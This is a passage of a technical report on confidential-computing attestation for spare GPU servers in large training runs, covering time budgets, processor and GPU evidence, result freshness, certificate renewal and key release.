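Attestation wastes much less GPU time in this design because it can take place while the failed replica rebuilds. An added minute idles one twelfth of the GPUs instead of all of them, so the fraction of GPU time lost is a/(12M). At one failure every 18 minutes, the loss is 0.46 percentage points instead of 5.6. This is slightly less than the same minute would waste in a synchronous job that fails every 3.1 hours.

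The spare has to finish attesting before its replica rejoins, because a delay at that point makes all twelve replicas wait and eliminates the saving. The other machines in the failed replica still wait for the new one, so one slow verification can idle more than 8,000 GPUs. If two replicas are down at once, the idle GPU time from each adds up.

Continuing with eleven replicas also means training on less data in some steps. Salpekar and colleagues found no lasting effect on accuracy in experiments with 256 GPUs, though they acknowledge that this may not hold at full scale.

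### The time budget

The same formula gives the longest delay that an operator can accept. If attestation may cost at most one percentage point of effective training time, and every failure requires it, the budget for each failure is:

- 112 seconds at one failure every 3.1 hours
- 30 seconds at one every 50 minutes
- 11 seconds at one every 18 minutes
- 130 seconds at one every 18 minutes, if only one of twelve replicas waits

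The budget covers only time on the critical path, so attestation can take longer if part of it overlaps with other recovery work. In an ordinary restart, the spare doesn't need the job's secrets until it loads the checkpoint. If its confidential virtual machine is already running, it can attest while the operator's software stops the old job and reschedules. In the 8,192-GPU example, stopping and rescheduling take about two minutes.

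Attestation can start even earlier, because a machine's evidence doesn't depend on the rank it will take. The operator can ask a spare to attest as soon as monitoring reports a failure, before anyone knows which machine to replace. Locating the fault often takes another 2 to 15 minutes. If no machine needs replacing, the operator has wasted only one verification. ByteDance resolved roughly one third of failures by evicting a machine immediately, and in those cases there is no fault-locating time for attestation to overlap with.

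A hot spare has no comparable gap. If a system recovers in 20 seconds, a minute of attestation after the failure makes the recovery four times as long. To avoid this delay, the spare has to attest beforehand and hold a result that the verifier still accepts when the failure occurs. The only attestation steps left on the critical path are then confirming that result and checking certificates with the new peers.

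## What must a replacement machine prove, and how long does the proof take?

A server with eight GPUs must produce at least nine signed reports, one from its processor and one from each GPU. These reports must show that the hardware is genuine, that its protection modes are on, and that the software matches the admission policy. In published tests with one GPU, producing and checking this evidence took 1.2 to 8.3 seconds. The confidential virtual machine has to start first, which takes about 20 seconds.

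### Measuring the virtual machine

On AMD processors, the host loads a virtual machine's initial memory one page at a time, and the processor updates a hash after each page. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists what goes into the hash. If Dₙ is its value after page n, then

Dₙ = SHA-384(Dₙ₋₁, SHA-384(contents of page n), address, page type, permissions)

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. The final value is the measurement in the machine's evidence. Each value depends on the one before, so the measurement changes if the host alters a page, moves it, or loads the pages in a different order. The contents of a page reserved for the machine's own secrets stay out of the hash, since otherwise no two launches would match.

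*SoK* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, explains that the launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, the program that starts the operating system. The measurement can be extended through QEMU, the software that runs the virtual machine on the host. QEMU hashes the kernel and other boot files and writes the results into a table in the measured memory. The firmware then hashes the files itself and compares them with the table. The untrusted operator controls QEMU, but entering a false hash would change the launch measurement. The disk needs its own protection, such as a kernel feature that checks each block against a measured hash.

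Reference values can also depend on launch settings. *Protect data offloaded to GPU-accelerated environments with OpenShift sandboxed containers*, a 2026 Red Hat guide by Carvalho, Banerjee and Zhang, computes them with a tool that takes the kernel command line and the maximum processor count as inputs. An operator should therefore start spares with the same settings as the machines they may replace.

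### The processor's report

Once the virtual machine is running, it requests a signed report. On AMD systems, a security processor on the chip produces the report. Intel's TDX needs two steps, which CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) traces on Google Cloud. The virtual machine first obtains a local report that only the same computer can check. A protected program outside the virtual machine then signs a version that a remote verifier can check.

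The TDX report has separate fields for measurements of Intel's TDX software, the virtual firmware, and the software that starts later. It also has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine fills with data it chooses. The verifier follows the certificates from the signature up to Intel's root certificate, checks whether Intel has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with the reference values. It must also reject a virtual machine in debug mode, because the host can inspect that machine's memory.

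CENSUS tried to calculate reference values independently. For an Ubuntu image, one of the fields for later software matched the calculation exactly, and a Google tool reproduced the firmware's measurement. Intel offered no way to rebuild its TDX software and check the software's measurement, so anyone writing a policy in April 2025 had to accept that value without verifying it.

### Each GPU's report

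NVIDIA publishes few details of how its GPUs attest. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100 by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the GPU:

1. The GPU starts from boot code that nobody can change after manufacture, and this code authenticates the firmware.
2. The NVIDIA driver in the confidential virtual machine agrees on a shared secret with the GPU, using a standard device-authentication protocol called SPDM. The keys that protect their later traffic all derive from this secret.
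3. The verifier collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one.
4. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether each certificate is still good.
5. It obtains the GPU's signed report, which has 64 records of measured firmware and settings. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board.
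6. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of accepted measurements for those versions, called reference integrity manifests, and compares them with the report.
7. If everything matches, the virtual machine can set the GPU to its ready state, and the GPU will accept work.

A match in step 6 means that the firmware is what NVIDIA published for that version. An older driver can also have a valid manifest, so the comparison doesn't enforce a minimum version. In Red Hat's default configuration, the GPU policy requires no reference values and leaves all measurement checks to NVIDIA. A model's owner who wants to refuse an old driver has to add a rule for that.

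CENSUS points out that the GPU's report also omits the driver, although it covers the firmware that the driver loads, and that a malicious driver could interfere with the key agreement in step 2. The processor's evidence must therefore cover the driver.

Software stacks respond differently when this check fails. The design in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* halts the launch and leaves the disk encrypted. In NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, an older guide with examples from 2023, the container still starts, but GPU programs stop with an error that the system is not initialised. Recovery software that looks only for a running container would count such a machine as a ready spare, so it should check the verifier's result instead.

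### Tying the reports together

For nine valid reports to count as proof, the verifier must be able to tell that they all come from the same machine and are recent. The nonce shows that a report is recent, because a report that includes it can't predate the verifier's request.

The machine must also prove that the report describes the machine at the other end of the connection, which a nonce doesn't show. To do this, it creates a key pair inside its encrypted memory and puts a hash of the public key, or of a certificate containing it, into its processor's report. A secret encrypted to that key can then be read only inside the virtual machine that the report describes. Without this link, an attacker could present a good machine's report and receive the secret on a different machine.

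The GPUs need a link to the same virtual machine. Intel's service for checking processor and GPU together didn't work on Google Cloud when CENSUS ran its tests, so its engineers joined the two checks themselves:

1. The client sends a nonce. The machine creates a key pair and a certificate, and puts the nonce and the certificate's hash into the processor's report.
2. The client checks the report and both values, then opens an encrypted connection that accepts only that certificate.
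3. A program on the machine confirms that the GPU is ready, in confidential mode and not in development mode. It then collects the GPU's evidence and returns a token over the same connection.
4. The client checks the token with NVIDIA's service and sends the workload through the connection.

The link depends on the measured software. The processor's evidence identifies the program and driver that talk to the GPU, and the driver shares session keys with that particular GPU. In CENSUS, the machine under test also picks the nonce for the GPU, so the client relies on the measured program to choose a new one each time. If the verifier supplied the nonce for every report, the client would not have to rely on the program for this.

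With eight GPUs, the verifier should also require eight different device certificates. Otherwise, one good GPU could answer for all of them.

### The verifier's decision

Red Hat's guide describes the exchange for Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker. The machine contacts the key broker, receives a challenge and returns its processor and GPU evidence together. Trustee checks the processor evidence itself and sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. Trustee then applies a separate policy to each and issues a token with the results. When the machine requests a key, the broker applies a further policy to that token before releasing the key.

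The token grades the processor and GPU in eight categories, such as hardware, configuration and file system. A value from 2 to 31 affirms a category. According to Red Hat, the default release policy requires all categories to be affirmed, but the guide's sample token affirms only three of the eight for each device. The other five, including file system and instance identity, have a value of 0, yet the overall status of both devices is "affirming". An owner who depends on a verified disk should test whether the policy refuses a machine without one.

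These checks also rely on three services run by NVIDIA, for remote attestation, manifests and revocation. Running the verifier locally removes the need for the first, but the local verifier that Gu and colleagues describe still contacts the other two. An outage at either can delay a spare that attests only after a failure.

### Health checks

A spare needs both attestation and health checks. A genuine GPU with approved firmware can still be faulty, and a server with altered firmware may pass every stress test.

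Hardware tests also miss faults. Wan and colleagues found that one vendor's diagnostic missed 30% of the machines with silent data corruption. A test with the same miss rate would have missed, on average, about two of the seven servers that caused such errors in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Repeating the test would help only if it missed different machines each time.

Confidential mode makes some performance tests harder. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's profiler turns off its GPU tracing in this mode and that the usual GPU event timers can return negative times. NVIDIA restricts both on purpose because detailed timing could leak information. A test for slow GPUs has to time the whole task from outside, or read a GPU clock register that still works.

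Earlier jobs can also leave a confidential GPU in a state where it appears fully busy but runs slowly. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% slowdown for a workload whose real slowdown was 2%, so they rebooted between later runs. An operator who lends spares to other jobs should reboot those spares before measuring their speed.

Long hardware tests are best run before the machine attests or holds any keys, because a reboot after attestation would mean attesting again. A short speed test can follow once the GPUs are ready in confidential mode, as long as the test program is part of the approved software.

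### What current products support

Large training jobs generally use servers with eight GPUs, and support for confidential virtual machines of that size has changed quickly. NVIDIA's 2023 guide allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. Driver 580.65.06 supported eight Hopper GPUs together but only one Blackwell GPU, according to NVIDIA's release notes for it. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists multi-GPU virtual machines for the B200, and for the H100 and H200 in a mode called protected PCIe. It lists the RTX Pro 6000 for single-GPU use only. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe version 1.0.0 of this Kubernetes design as generally available.

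On Hopper, protected PCIe mode places eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's announcement, the mode leaves NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted to improve performance. A complete Hopper server has 13 components to attest: the processor side, eight GPUs and four switches.

Blackwell has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The feature arrived after the first Blackwell releases. A user in the thread confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with a 590-series driver, and Asad and Grunseid ran their eight-GPU training tests with driver 595.71.05.

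Whichever supported GPU a host uses, all its GPUs must be in confidential mode, and if it has several, they must all belong to the same virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* extends this rule to the switches. An operator also can't divide a confidential GPU among several virtual machines, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. The smallest spare is therefore a whole server, and the operator can't lend half its GPUs to someone else while it is on standby.

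Products built on this hardware can be more limited. Red Hat's May 2026 guide allows one confidential GPU per pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. It also requires every server in the cluster to use the same processor technology, so an Intel spare can't replace an AMD machine. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's confidential H100 service requires a machine type with a single GPU. As described, neither product can supply an eight-GPU replacement.

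Limited cloud capacity can also delay a replacement. During CENSUS's tests in 2025, ordinary requests for H100 virtual machines could take up to two weeks to fill. An operator who rents machines would need to reserve spares in advance, however fast attestation is.

### Measured times

The processor's report adds negligible time to the proof. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) measured about 4.4 milliseconds for one SEV-SNP report. The processor serves requests one at a time, so the last of ten simultaneous requests finished after about 44 milliseconds.

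Adding a GPU raises the total attestation time to seconds. *EnclaveX* measured an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs for a TDX virtual machine with one H200. The setup favoured speed because the verifier and Intel's supporting services ran on the same host, and the verifier skipped GPU measurements it didn't recognise. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), attesting an SEV-SNP virtual machine and its GPU averaged 8.3 seconds, also over 100 runs. Online lookups may explain part of the difference, but the processors and verification software differed too.

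EnclaveX's own attestation method appears much faster, at 0.015 seconds on average. But the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.151 seconds, which is slightly higher than is possible for 100 non-negative times with that average. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the table below omits both.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* suggests caching reports to reduce the delay. A cached report can't contain a new nonce, so this would weaken the check that the report is recent. Caching NVIDIA's manifests is safer because machines with the same driver and VBIOS versions use the same manifests.

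Starting the virtual machine takes longer than attesting it. The same paper reports about 6.5 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine. Its speed comparisons imply about 18 seconds for a confidential one, which requires extra steps such as measuring its initial memory.

An older test gives a similar result. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) averaged launch times over 1,000 launches on AMD's earlier SEV technology. If its columns follow the order of its text, an ordinary SEV virtual machine took about 21 seconds to start, with 5.3 seconds in firmware, 2.5 in the kernel and 13.4 starting other software. The paper's own design took about 29 seconds, or 46 with an encrypted disk image. A spare that boots from an encrypted disk may therefore need considerably longer than 20 seconds.

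A confidential virtual machine must also accept its memory before using it, which prevents the host from swapping pages unnoticed. The work grows with the amount of memory, and a GPU server can have terabytes. Linux can postpone part of this work until programs need the memory, but that may only move the delay into the warm-up.

Changing a GPU's confidential mode requires a reset. NVIDIA's management software also removes its own components from the server, detaches the GPU from its driver and restores the components afterward. The operator must first make sure no other jobs are running on the server.

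| Step | Measured time | Hardware and source | Can it precede the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot the physical server | no figure found | | yes |
| Change the GPU's mode and reset it | no figure found | | yes |
| Start the confidential virtual machine | about 18 s, calculated | AMD SEV-SNP; *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* | yes |
| Start the confidential virtual machine | about 21 s | AMD SEV; *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* | yes |
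| Accept memory | no separate figure found | | yes |
| Generate the processor's report | 0.0044 s | AMD SEV-SNP; *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* | yes, while the result is valid |
| Produce and check processor and GPU evidence | 1.16 s | Intel TDX, one H200, local verifier; *EnclaveX* | yes, while the result is valid |
| Produce and check processor and GPU evidence | 8.3 s | AMD SEV-SNP, one GPU; *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* | yes, while the result is valid |
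| Produce and check evidence for eight GPUs | no figure found | | yes, while the result is valid |
| Produce and check evidence on Blackwell | no figure found | | yes, while the result is valid |
| Network round trip to a remote verifier | no separate figure found | | yes, while the result is valid |

Installing software can take much longer than any measured step. CENSUS took about 20 minutes to provision its machine with a script that installed drivers and libraries at first boot. Building the drivers and libraries into the image would avoid most of that delay and make them easier to measure.

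The time for eight GPUs has to be estimated. If the verifier checks all eight in parallel without slowing down, it takes about as long as for a single GPU, 1.2 to 8.3 seconds. If it repeats the whole procedure for each GPU in turn, it takes 9 to 66 seconds. Starting the virtual machine after the failure adds about 18 seconds, so the estimated total across both cases is 19 to 84 seconds. This excludes the server's boot, any mode change, and extra time for accepting a large memory or reaching a distant verifier.

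At one failure every 3.1 hours, a loss of one percentage point allows 112 seconds per failure. Even the slowest estimate fits within that limit if the server is already on and its GPUs are in the right mode. At one failure every 18 minutes, the limit is 11 seconds, so the virtual machine must already be running when the failure happens. Even then, checking eight GPUs one after another could take too long.

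## How much can be attested in advance, and when does the result expire?

A spare can complete its whole attestation before any machine fails, but the result describes the spare only as it was during the check. A run of 1,024 machines with four spares uses about 1.23 spares a day, so each spare waits 3.3 days on average before it is needed if the operator refills the pool quickly. In that time the host's firmware can change, or the model's owner can withdraw approval for the software that the spare runs. The operator has to decide how often to repeat the check and what to confirm when a spare joins the run.

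### The states of a spare

The life of a spare has six states:

| State | Condition for entering it |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | The owner has recorded the identities of the machine's processor and GPUs and allows these devices to join |
| Healthy | The machine has passed its hardware tests since the last repair or change of parts |
| Attested | The verifier has accepted its evidence under the current policy |
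| Waiting | It holds an unexpired certificate, and its job environment is ready |
| Promoted | It has passed the promotion check and received its ranks |
| Evicted | The run has removed it, and its former peers refuse its messages |

Enrolment is necessary because a manufacturer certifies every genuine device of a given kind. *RFC 9334 RATS Arch & Terms* (2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) attestation architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops, not every healthy laptop from the same maker. Owners of a training run have a similar reason to restrict enrolment, since anyone who physically possesses a machine has more ways to attack it.

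AMD processors normally include a chip identifier in their reports. Some cloud providers prefer not to reveal it, and *AMD SEV-SNP* describes an alternative signing key whose certificates omit it. An owner who rents machines that use this key would have to recognise them by their GPUs' identity keys.

Several events send a waiting spare back to an earlier state:

| Event | Returns to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
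| The virtual machine restarts | Healthy | It has lost the private key that its certificate names |
| A GPU resets | Healthy | The GPU may now be in a different mode, and its session keys are gone |
| Someone detaches or replaces a GPU | Enrolled, once the owner has recorded any new part | The old health tests no longer apply |
| Processor or GPU firmware changes | Healthy | The verifier accepted a different version |
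| The owner issues a new policy version | Healthy | The verifier applied the old rules |
| The owner revokes a reference value | Healthy, but with a new software image | The same software would fail again |
| The certificate expires | Healthy | No current result remains |
| A health test fails | Enrolled | The machine needs repair |

An evicted machine also returns to enrolled after its repair and repeats every later step.

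Some of these events are hard to notice from outside. Gu and colleagues found that a GPU can store a new confidential-mode setting that takes effect only at the next reset. If someone changes the setting while a spare waits, the GPU keeps working as before but loses its protection when it resets. Their threat model also includes attackers who rewrite a GPU's firmware or move the GPU to another virtual machine.

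According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a host can load new SEV-SNP firmware and processor microcode without a reboot, so a long uptime doesn't prove that the firmware is unchanged. AMD's attestation report helps because it gives the firmware versions both at launch and at the time of the report. Its newest format does the same for mitigations, the protections against particular vulnerabilities.

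These fields can reveal a spare that started on flawed firmware and received the fix later. The policy needs a rule for this case, because the flaw may have exposed the virtual machine's memory before the update. Restarting the spare is the cautious choice, and it causes little disruption while nobody is waiting for the machine.

A firmware update can also make a good spare fail verification for a while. Verifiers apply their minimum to the firmware version behind the report's signing key, which the report lists separately. That version can lag behind the installed firmware until AMD makes new certificates available. If the owner raises the minimum on the day of the update, a spare that already runs the new firmware may not pass. Waiting for the new certificates avoids this but leaves the older version acceptable for longer.

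### Carrying a result or requesting a new one

RFC 9334 calls any entity that acts on an attestation result a relying party. In a training run, the relying parties are the key broker and the machines that will exchange data with the spare. The RFC describes two ways of getting the result to them.

In the passport model, the spare sends its evidence to the verifier, stores the signed result it receives, and presents that result to each relying party, much as a traveller shows a passport at a border. In the background-check model, the spare sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the answer, much as an employer confirms a candidate's qualifications with a university.

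| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| What the spare presents at promotion | A result it received earlier | New evidence |
| What the relying party waits for | A check of the signature and expiry date | The evidence, then the verifier's decision |
| Likely delay with eight GPUs | About one network round trip | 1.2 to 66 seconds |
| Effect of a revoked reference value | None until the result expires, unless the relying party checks separately | The spare fails |
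| When the verifier must be reachable | When it issues or renews the result | At promotion |

The range for the background check is the earlier estimate for eight GPUs.

A background check by every peer would be far too slow. If each of the 127 surviving machines in the earlier example sent its own nonce, the spare's processor would have to sign 127 reports, which would take about 0.56 seconds at 4.4 milliseconds each. Checking the GPU evidence 127 times in sequence would take almost two and a half minutes, even at EnclaveX's 1.16 seconds per check.

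RFC 9334 also describes a combination that avoids this repetition. One relying party runs a background check and returns the result to the machine, which then uses it as a passport with other relying parties. For a replacement, a single attested service could make the current admission decision, and the other machines would only have to check the service's signature on it.

Connections between machines in C8s follow the passport model as RFC 9334 defines it, although Asad and colleagues say the verifier takes the background-check role. A machine sends evidence straight to the verifier and later shows its peers the certificate it received. Releasing a key is closer to a background check, since the broker that releases the key also evaluates the evidence. C8s therefore has a quick path for connections and a stricter one for keys, and a certificate that peers accept doesn't guarantee that the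 broker would still release a key.

### What a fresh report shows

RFC 9334 defines a result as fresh if it still reflects the machine's latest state and the verifier used the latest policy and reference values. It gives three ways to establish when evidence was produced:

- The machine signs a timestamp. Both sides then need trustworthy clocks, and many protected environments have access only to the host's clock.
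- The verifier sends a nonce, and the machine signs it. This needs no shared clock, but it does need an extra round trip and a record of each nonce sent.
- A service broadcasts a new identifier at intervals, and machines include the latest one in their evidence. Many machines can share it, but an attacker who delays the broadcasts can make old evidence appear current.

None of these methods can rule out a change immediately after the check. RFC 9334 treats this race condition as unavoidable and leaves the maximum acceptable age to each policy.

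A nonce has another limit that is especially important for spares. It proves when the machine signed the report, but the values inside may be much older. A running SEV-SNP virtual machine can request a new report with a new nonce at any time, but the measurement in it is always the one from launch. A spare that attests every ten minutes for three days returns the same measurement more than 400 times.

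Repeated reports are still useful because they show the current firmware version and whether certain protections are active. A report containing the same public key as before is also good evidence that the original virtual machine is still running, because a restart would have destroyed the private key. A restart with different software would change the measurement.

The reports can't show that nobody has broken into the virtual machine since it started, because the launch measurement doesn't change when an attacker exploits a bug in the approved software. *AMD SEV-SNP* points out that an attacker who gets in before the machine requests a report can also obtain a report that attests to a key the attacker controls. A compromised spare could therefore renew its certificate on schedule, and checking it more often wouldn't prevent this.

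Evidence on Azure can look fresher than it is. *SoK* reports that the platform requests the hardware report while the virtual machine loads and then stores it. Microsoft's attestation service can add new data to the token it issues, which makes the token fresh, but the report inside still dates from when the virtual machine loaded. A firmware update since then might not appear in it.

The other weakness was in Veraison, an open-source verifier. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) examined five of its modules, each for a different type of evidence. The three for processor platforms, including SEV-SNP, compared the signed nonce with the one sent. The two for trusted platform modules (TPMs), security chips that record measurements, repeated the expected nonce in their results without reading the one in the evidence, so they accepted an old report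 as new.

To fix this, the module had to pass the signed nonce to the policy, and the policy had to compare it with the session's nonce. After both changes, the same report passed in its original session and failed in a later one. The test used an emulated TPM on one workstation, but an operator can repeat it on any verifier by recording a good report from a spare, submitting it again under a new nonce, and confirming that the verifier rejects it.

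### What runtime measurement adds

To detect changes after launch, the virtual machine has to keep measuring itself. It can record the results in a virtual TPM, which provides the functions of the chip in software. A program can't overwrite a TPM's measurement register. It can only extend it, which replaces the value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement:

new value = H(old value, measurement)

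If the system measures malicious software before running it, the software can't remove the record that it was loaded. On AMD processors, the virtual TPM can run at a higher privilege level than the operating system, so even a compromised kernel can't alter its memory.

A verifier can then request these records repeatedly. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of communication between vehicles and roadside equipment, uses Keylime, an open-source framework, to check Linux's integrity measurements continuously against a policy. On a waiting spare, this could catch an administrator who starts an unapproved program, but it might miss an attacker who takes over an approved program without loading a new file.

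*PDRIMA* (2025), a design for the protected environment on Arm processors, also measures software that is already in memory. Once a set interval has passed, it rehashes kernel structures and trusted applications and compares the results with the original hashes. It covers only the static parts, such as program code, because ordinary data change constantly. It would therefore miss an attack that alters only data, or a change that the attacker reverses before the next measurement.

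Runtime measurement should be easier on a spare than on an active node. A spare runs few programs and rarely needs to start new ones, so its list of reference values can stay short. But omitting a harmless program from that list could disqualify a good spare.

### How often to repeat the check

No standard interval exists for repeating attestation. *ESAU* (2026), a paper on attestation for connected devices, says that the interval should depend on the threat, the required security and the available computing power, but that the studies it cites offer no practical rule for choosing one. It gives Keylime's default as two seconds. That would probably be too short for a full attestation of a server with eight GPUs.

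Suppose instead that four spares each attest every ten minutes. The verifier then handles 24 checks an hour, which include 192 GPU reports. If it checks one spare at a time, this work takes between 29 seconds and 26 minutes of every hour, depending on how long each check takes. A larger pool could overload a slow verifier, even though none of this work delays the job.

Now suppose that the owner revokes a reference value just after one of the spares has passed. The next check fails up to ten minutes later, and the verifier refuses to renew the certificate. The spare still has its previous certificate, however, and peers that look only at the signature and expiry date will accept it. The longest possible delay is

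time until the next check + certificate lifetime remaining at that point

If each check issues a new one-hour certificate, the last one still has 50 minutes left when the next check fails 10 minutes later, so the total is 60 minutes. Checking every minute would give the same total, 1 + 59.

| Certificate lifetime | Verifier finds the problem within | Peers may accept the spare for up to |
|---|---|---|
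| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| 12 hours | 10 minutes | 12 hours |

Removing the spare from the pool as soon as its check fails limits the delay to ten minutes, but an attested run can't depend on the operator being honest enough to do so.

Staggering the checks reduces the delay in finding problems that all the spares share. If the four spares attest 2.5 minutes apart, the verifier detects a revoked value within 2.5 minutes. It can detect one sooner by requesting attestation from every spare as soon as the owner changes the policy. Regular checks would then mainly detect changes that the owner didn't make, such as a firmware update by the host or the manufacturer's revocation of a device certificate.

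### Certificate renewal in C8s

C8s has no separate procedure for revoking a certificate. It relies on expiry and makes each renewal depend on a new attestation:

1. After the first attestation, the verifier issues a certificate for the public key named in the machine's report. Asad and colleagues measure the certificate's lifetime in hours rather than days.
2. Before the certificate expires, the machine attests again. The verifier checks its current report, the link to the key, the measurement and the minimum firmware version.
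3. If everything still passes, the machine receives a replacement certificate. If not, the old certificate remains valid until it expires, and then the machine can no longer connect.

This arrangement is simple and has no revocation service that could fail, but it can admit a replacement running software that the policy no longer accepts. For example, a spare might receive a six-hour certificate at 9:00, and the owner might revoke its kernel's measurement at 10:00. If a machine fails at 14:30, the spare's certificate is still valid, so its peers will accept it four and a half hours after the revocation. A machine with the same kernel that applied for its first certificate at 14:30 would not get one.

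Renewal alone therefore doesn't ensure that a spare meets the policy in force at promotion. Shortening certificate lifetimes to ten or fifteen minutes would narrow the gap, but every machine in the run would have to attest more often, including the thousands already training. Only the spares need such frequent checks for promotion, so an operator could give them shorter-lived certificates than the working members.

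Expiry also depends on the clocks of the machines that check it. If a surviving machine takes its time from the host, an operator could set the clock back and make an expired certificate look valid. AMD lists secure timekeeping among the optional features of its current processors. Machines without it need another trusted source of time.

For clients outside the cluster, C8s has a stricter mechanism called a freshness beacon. The verifier signs the current time, and the machine includes that signature in a new hardware report. The client can then confirm that the report is at most a few minutes old without sending its own nonce. C8s does not use this mechanism for connections between machines, because using one kind of signature in two protocols might let an attacker misuse it. An operator who wanted something similar for spares would need a different signature format.

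### A short check at promotion

The remaining gap can close at promotion without a full attestation. The service that performs this check must itself be attested, because a scheduler under the operator's control could simply skip it. The check has five steps:

1. The service sends the spare a new random challenge.
2. The spare signs the challenge with the private key that its certificate names.
3. The service verifies the signature, the certificate and its expiry date.
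4. It compares the policy version under which the verifier accepted the spare with the current version.
5. If everything matches, it approves the spare for this promotion. If only the policy version differs, the spare returns to the healthy state and must attest in full.

The signature shows that the machine now answering holds the key from the accepted report, and the new challenge rules out a recorded answer. A new mutual TLS connection, in which both sides prove they hold their keys, would prove the same thing.

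Comparing versions catches the revoked kernel in the six-hour example, but only if each result records which policy the verifier applied. Veraison includes a policy identifier in its results. C8s certificates would need a similar field, or the verifier could keep its own record. C8s already has a measured service where anyone can read the current and previous lists of accepted measurements, so the checking service wouldn't have to rely on the operator to report the current version.

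The version number should also only increase, because an old policy still carries the owner's valid signature and an operator could otherwise present it as the current one.

RFC 9334 provides a way to limit the age of the evidence as well. The relying party sends a second nonce at the time of use, and the machine signs it together with the age of its evidence. The relying party accepts if

(time since it sent the nonce) + (age of the evidence when the machine answered) < limit

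If the service sent its nonce two seconds ago and the spare gives an age of seven minutes, the total is 422 seconds, which is within a ten-minute limit. The seven-minute figure comes from the spare's own clock, so it is only as reliable as that clock. A verifier that records when it accepted each spare could supply the age instead.

The short check would not detect a firmware change since the last full attestation. To detect a change in processor firmware, the service can request a new hardware report containing the challenge, which takes only milliseconds. A GPU reset should be evident inside the virtual machine, because the driver and GPU would no longer share session keys, and a small test computation would fail. Changes that only a new GPU report can reveal will go undetected until the next scheduled check.

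Without that GPU report, promotion requires a network round trip, a few signatures and a comparison of version numbers. This should take well under a second on a local network, which is within the strictest budget calculated earlier, 11 seconds per failure. The main exception is a policy change just before the failure, because the spares may not have finished attesting under the new version. The owner can make this less likely by publishing the new policy a few minutes before it takes effect, which gives the spares time to attest. If the policy is changing because of an attack already under way, that delay would be unsafe, and the job has to wait for a full attestation.

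## Which keys may a spare hold before it is needed?

A spare can pass its promotion check in under a second and still be unable to train, because it has no keys to the code, the data or the model. Releasing the keys early avoids a delay at promotion, but the spare then holds valuable secrets for as long as it waits. It needs the code key early to prepare anything. The key to the model checkpoint can often be released later, because in many systems the surviving machines can send the model state directly to a replacement.

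### The secrets on a training machine

| Secret | Purpose | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Proves that this is the machine that attested | The ability to pose as the machine until its certificate expires, and to open any secret encrypted to this key |
| Peer certificate | Shows peers that the verifier accepted the machine | Nothing without the identity key, since the certificate itself is public |
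| Image key | Unlocks the container image | The training code, and any weights or credentials packed with it |
| Data key | Unlocks the training data | Every data file encrypted with it |
| Checkpoint key | Unlocks saved model state | The parameters and optimiser state in every checkpoint it covers |
| Session keys | Protect live connections | The traffic on those connections, which can include gradients and model state |

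The keys that encrypt data and checkpoints do the most lasting damage if stolen. Asad and colleagues assume that the storage operators are untrustworthy and see only ciphertext. Those operators may have kept a copy of every checkpoint. If someone gives them the key from a spare, they can read all those copies, and changing the key afterwards doesn't prevent this. If the job also uses that key to detect tampering, anyone who has it could forge a checkpoint that the job would accept.

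A stolen identity key is much less useful to an attacker once its certificate expires. Session keys carry even less risk, because the two ends of each connection agree on new ones and the C8s broker never holds them.

Some designs leave out the data key. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes a design for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own data. The design puts the model weights and code on an encrypted disk but deliberately leaves the data unencrypted, so that each participant can decide how to protect its own. A run whose operator must not see the dataset needs a data key as well.

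### How the broker delivers a key

Key wrapping means encrypting one key with another, so that it can pass through a service that shouldn't be able to read it. C8s uses this by default. The owner of the secret runs a service that stores it, and delivery works as follows:

1. When the machine starts, it makes a temporary key pair inside its encrypted memory.
2. It obtains an attestation report containing a hash of the public key. It sends the report and the public key to the broker.
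3. The broker checks its three conditions, which concern the machine, its container image and the policy for this particular key. It then forwards the request to the owner's service.
4. The owner's service checks the report again, independently, against the hardware maker's root of trust. It encrypts the secret to the machine's public key.
5. The broker passes the ciphertext to the machine, which decrypts it with the private key.

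An attacker who breaks into the broker therefore finds only ciphertext. The attacker can't substitute another public key either, because its hash wouldn't match the one in the report. The owner can also refuse any individual release.

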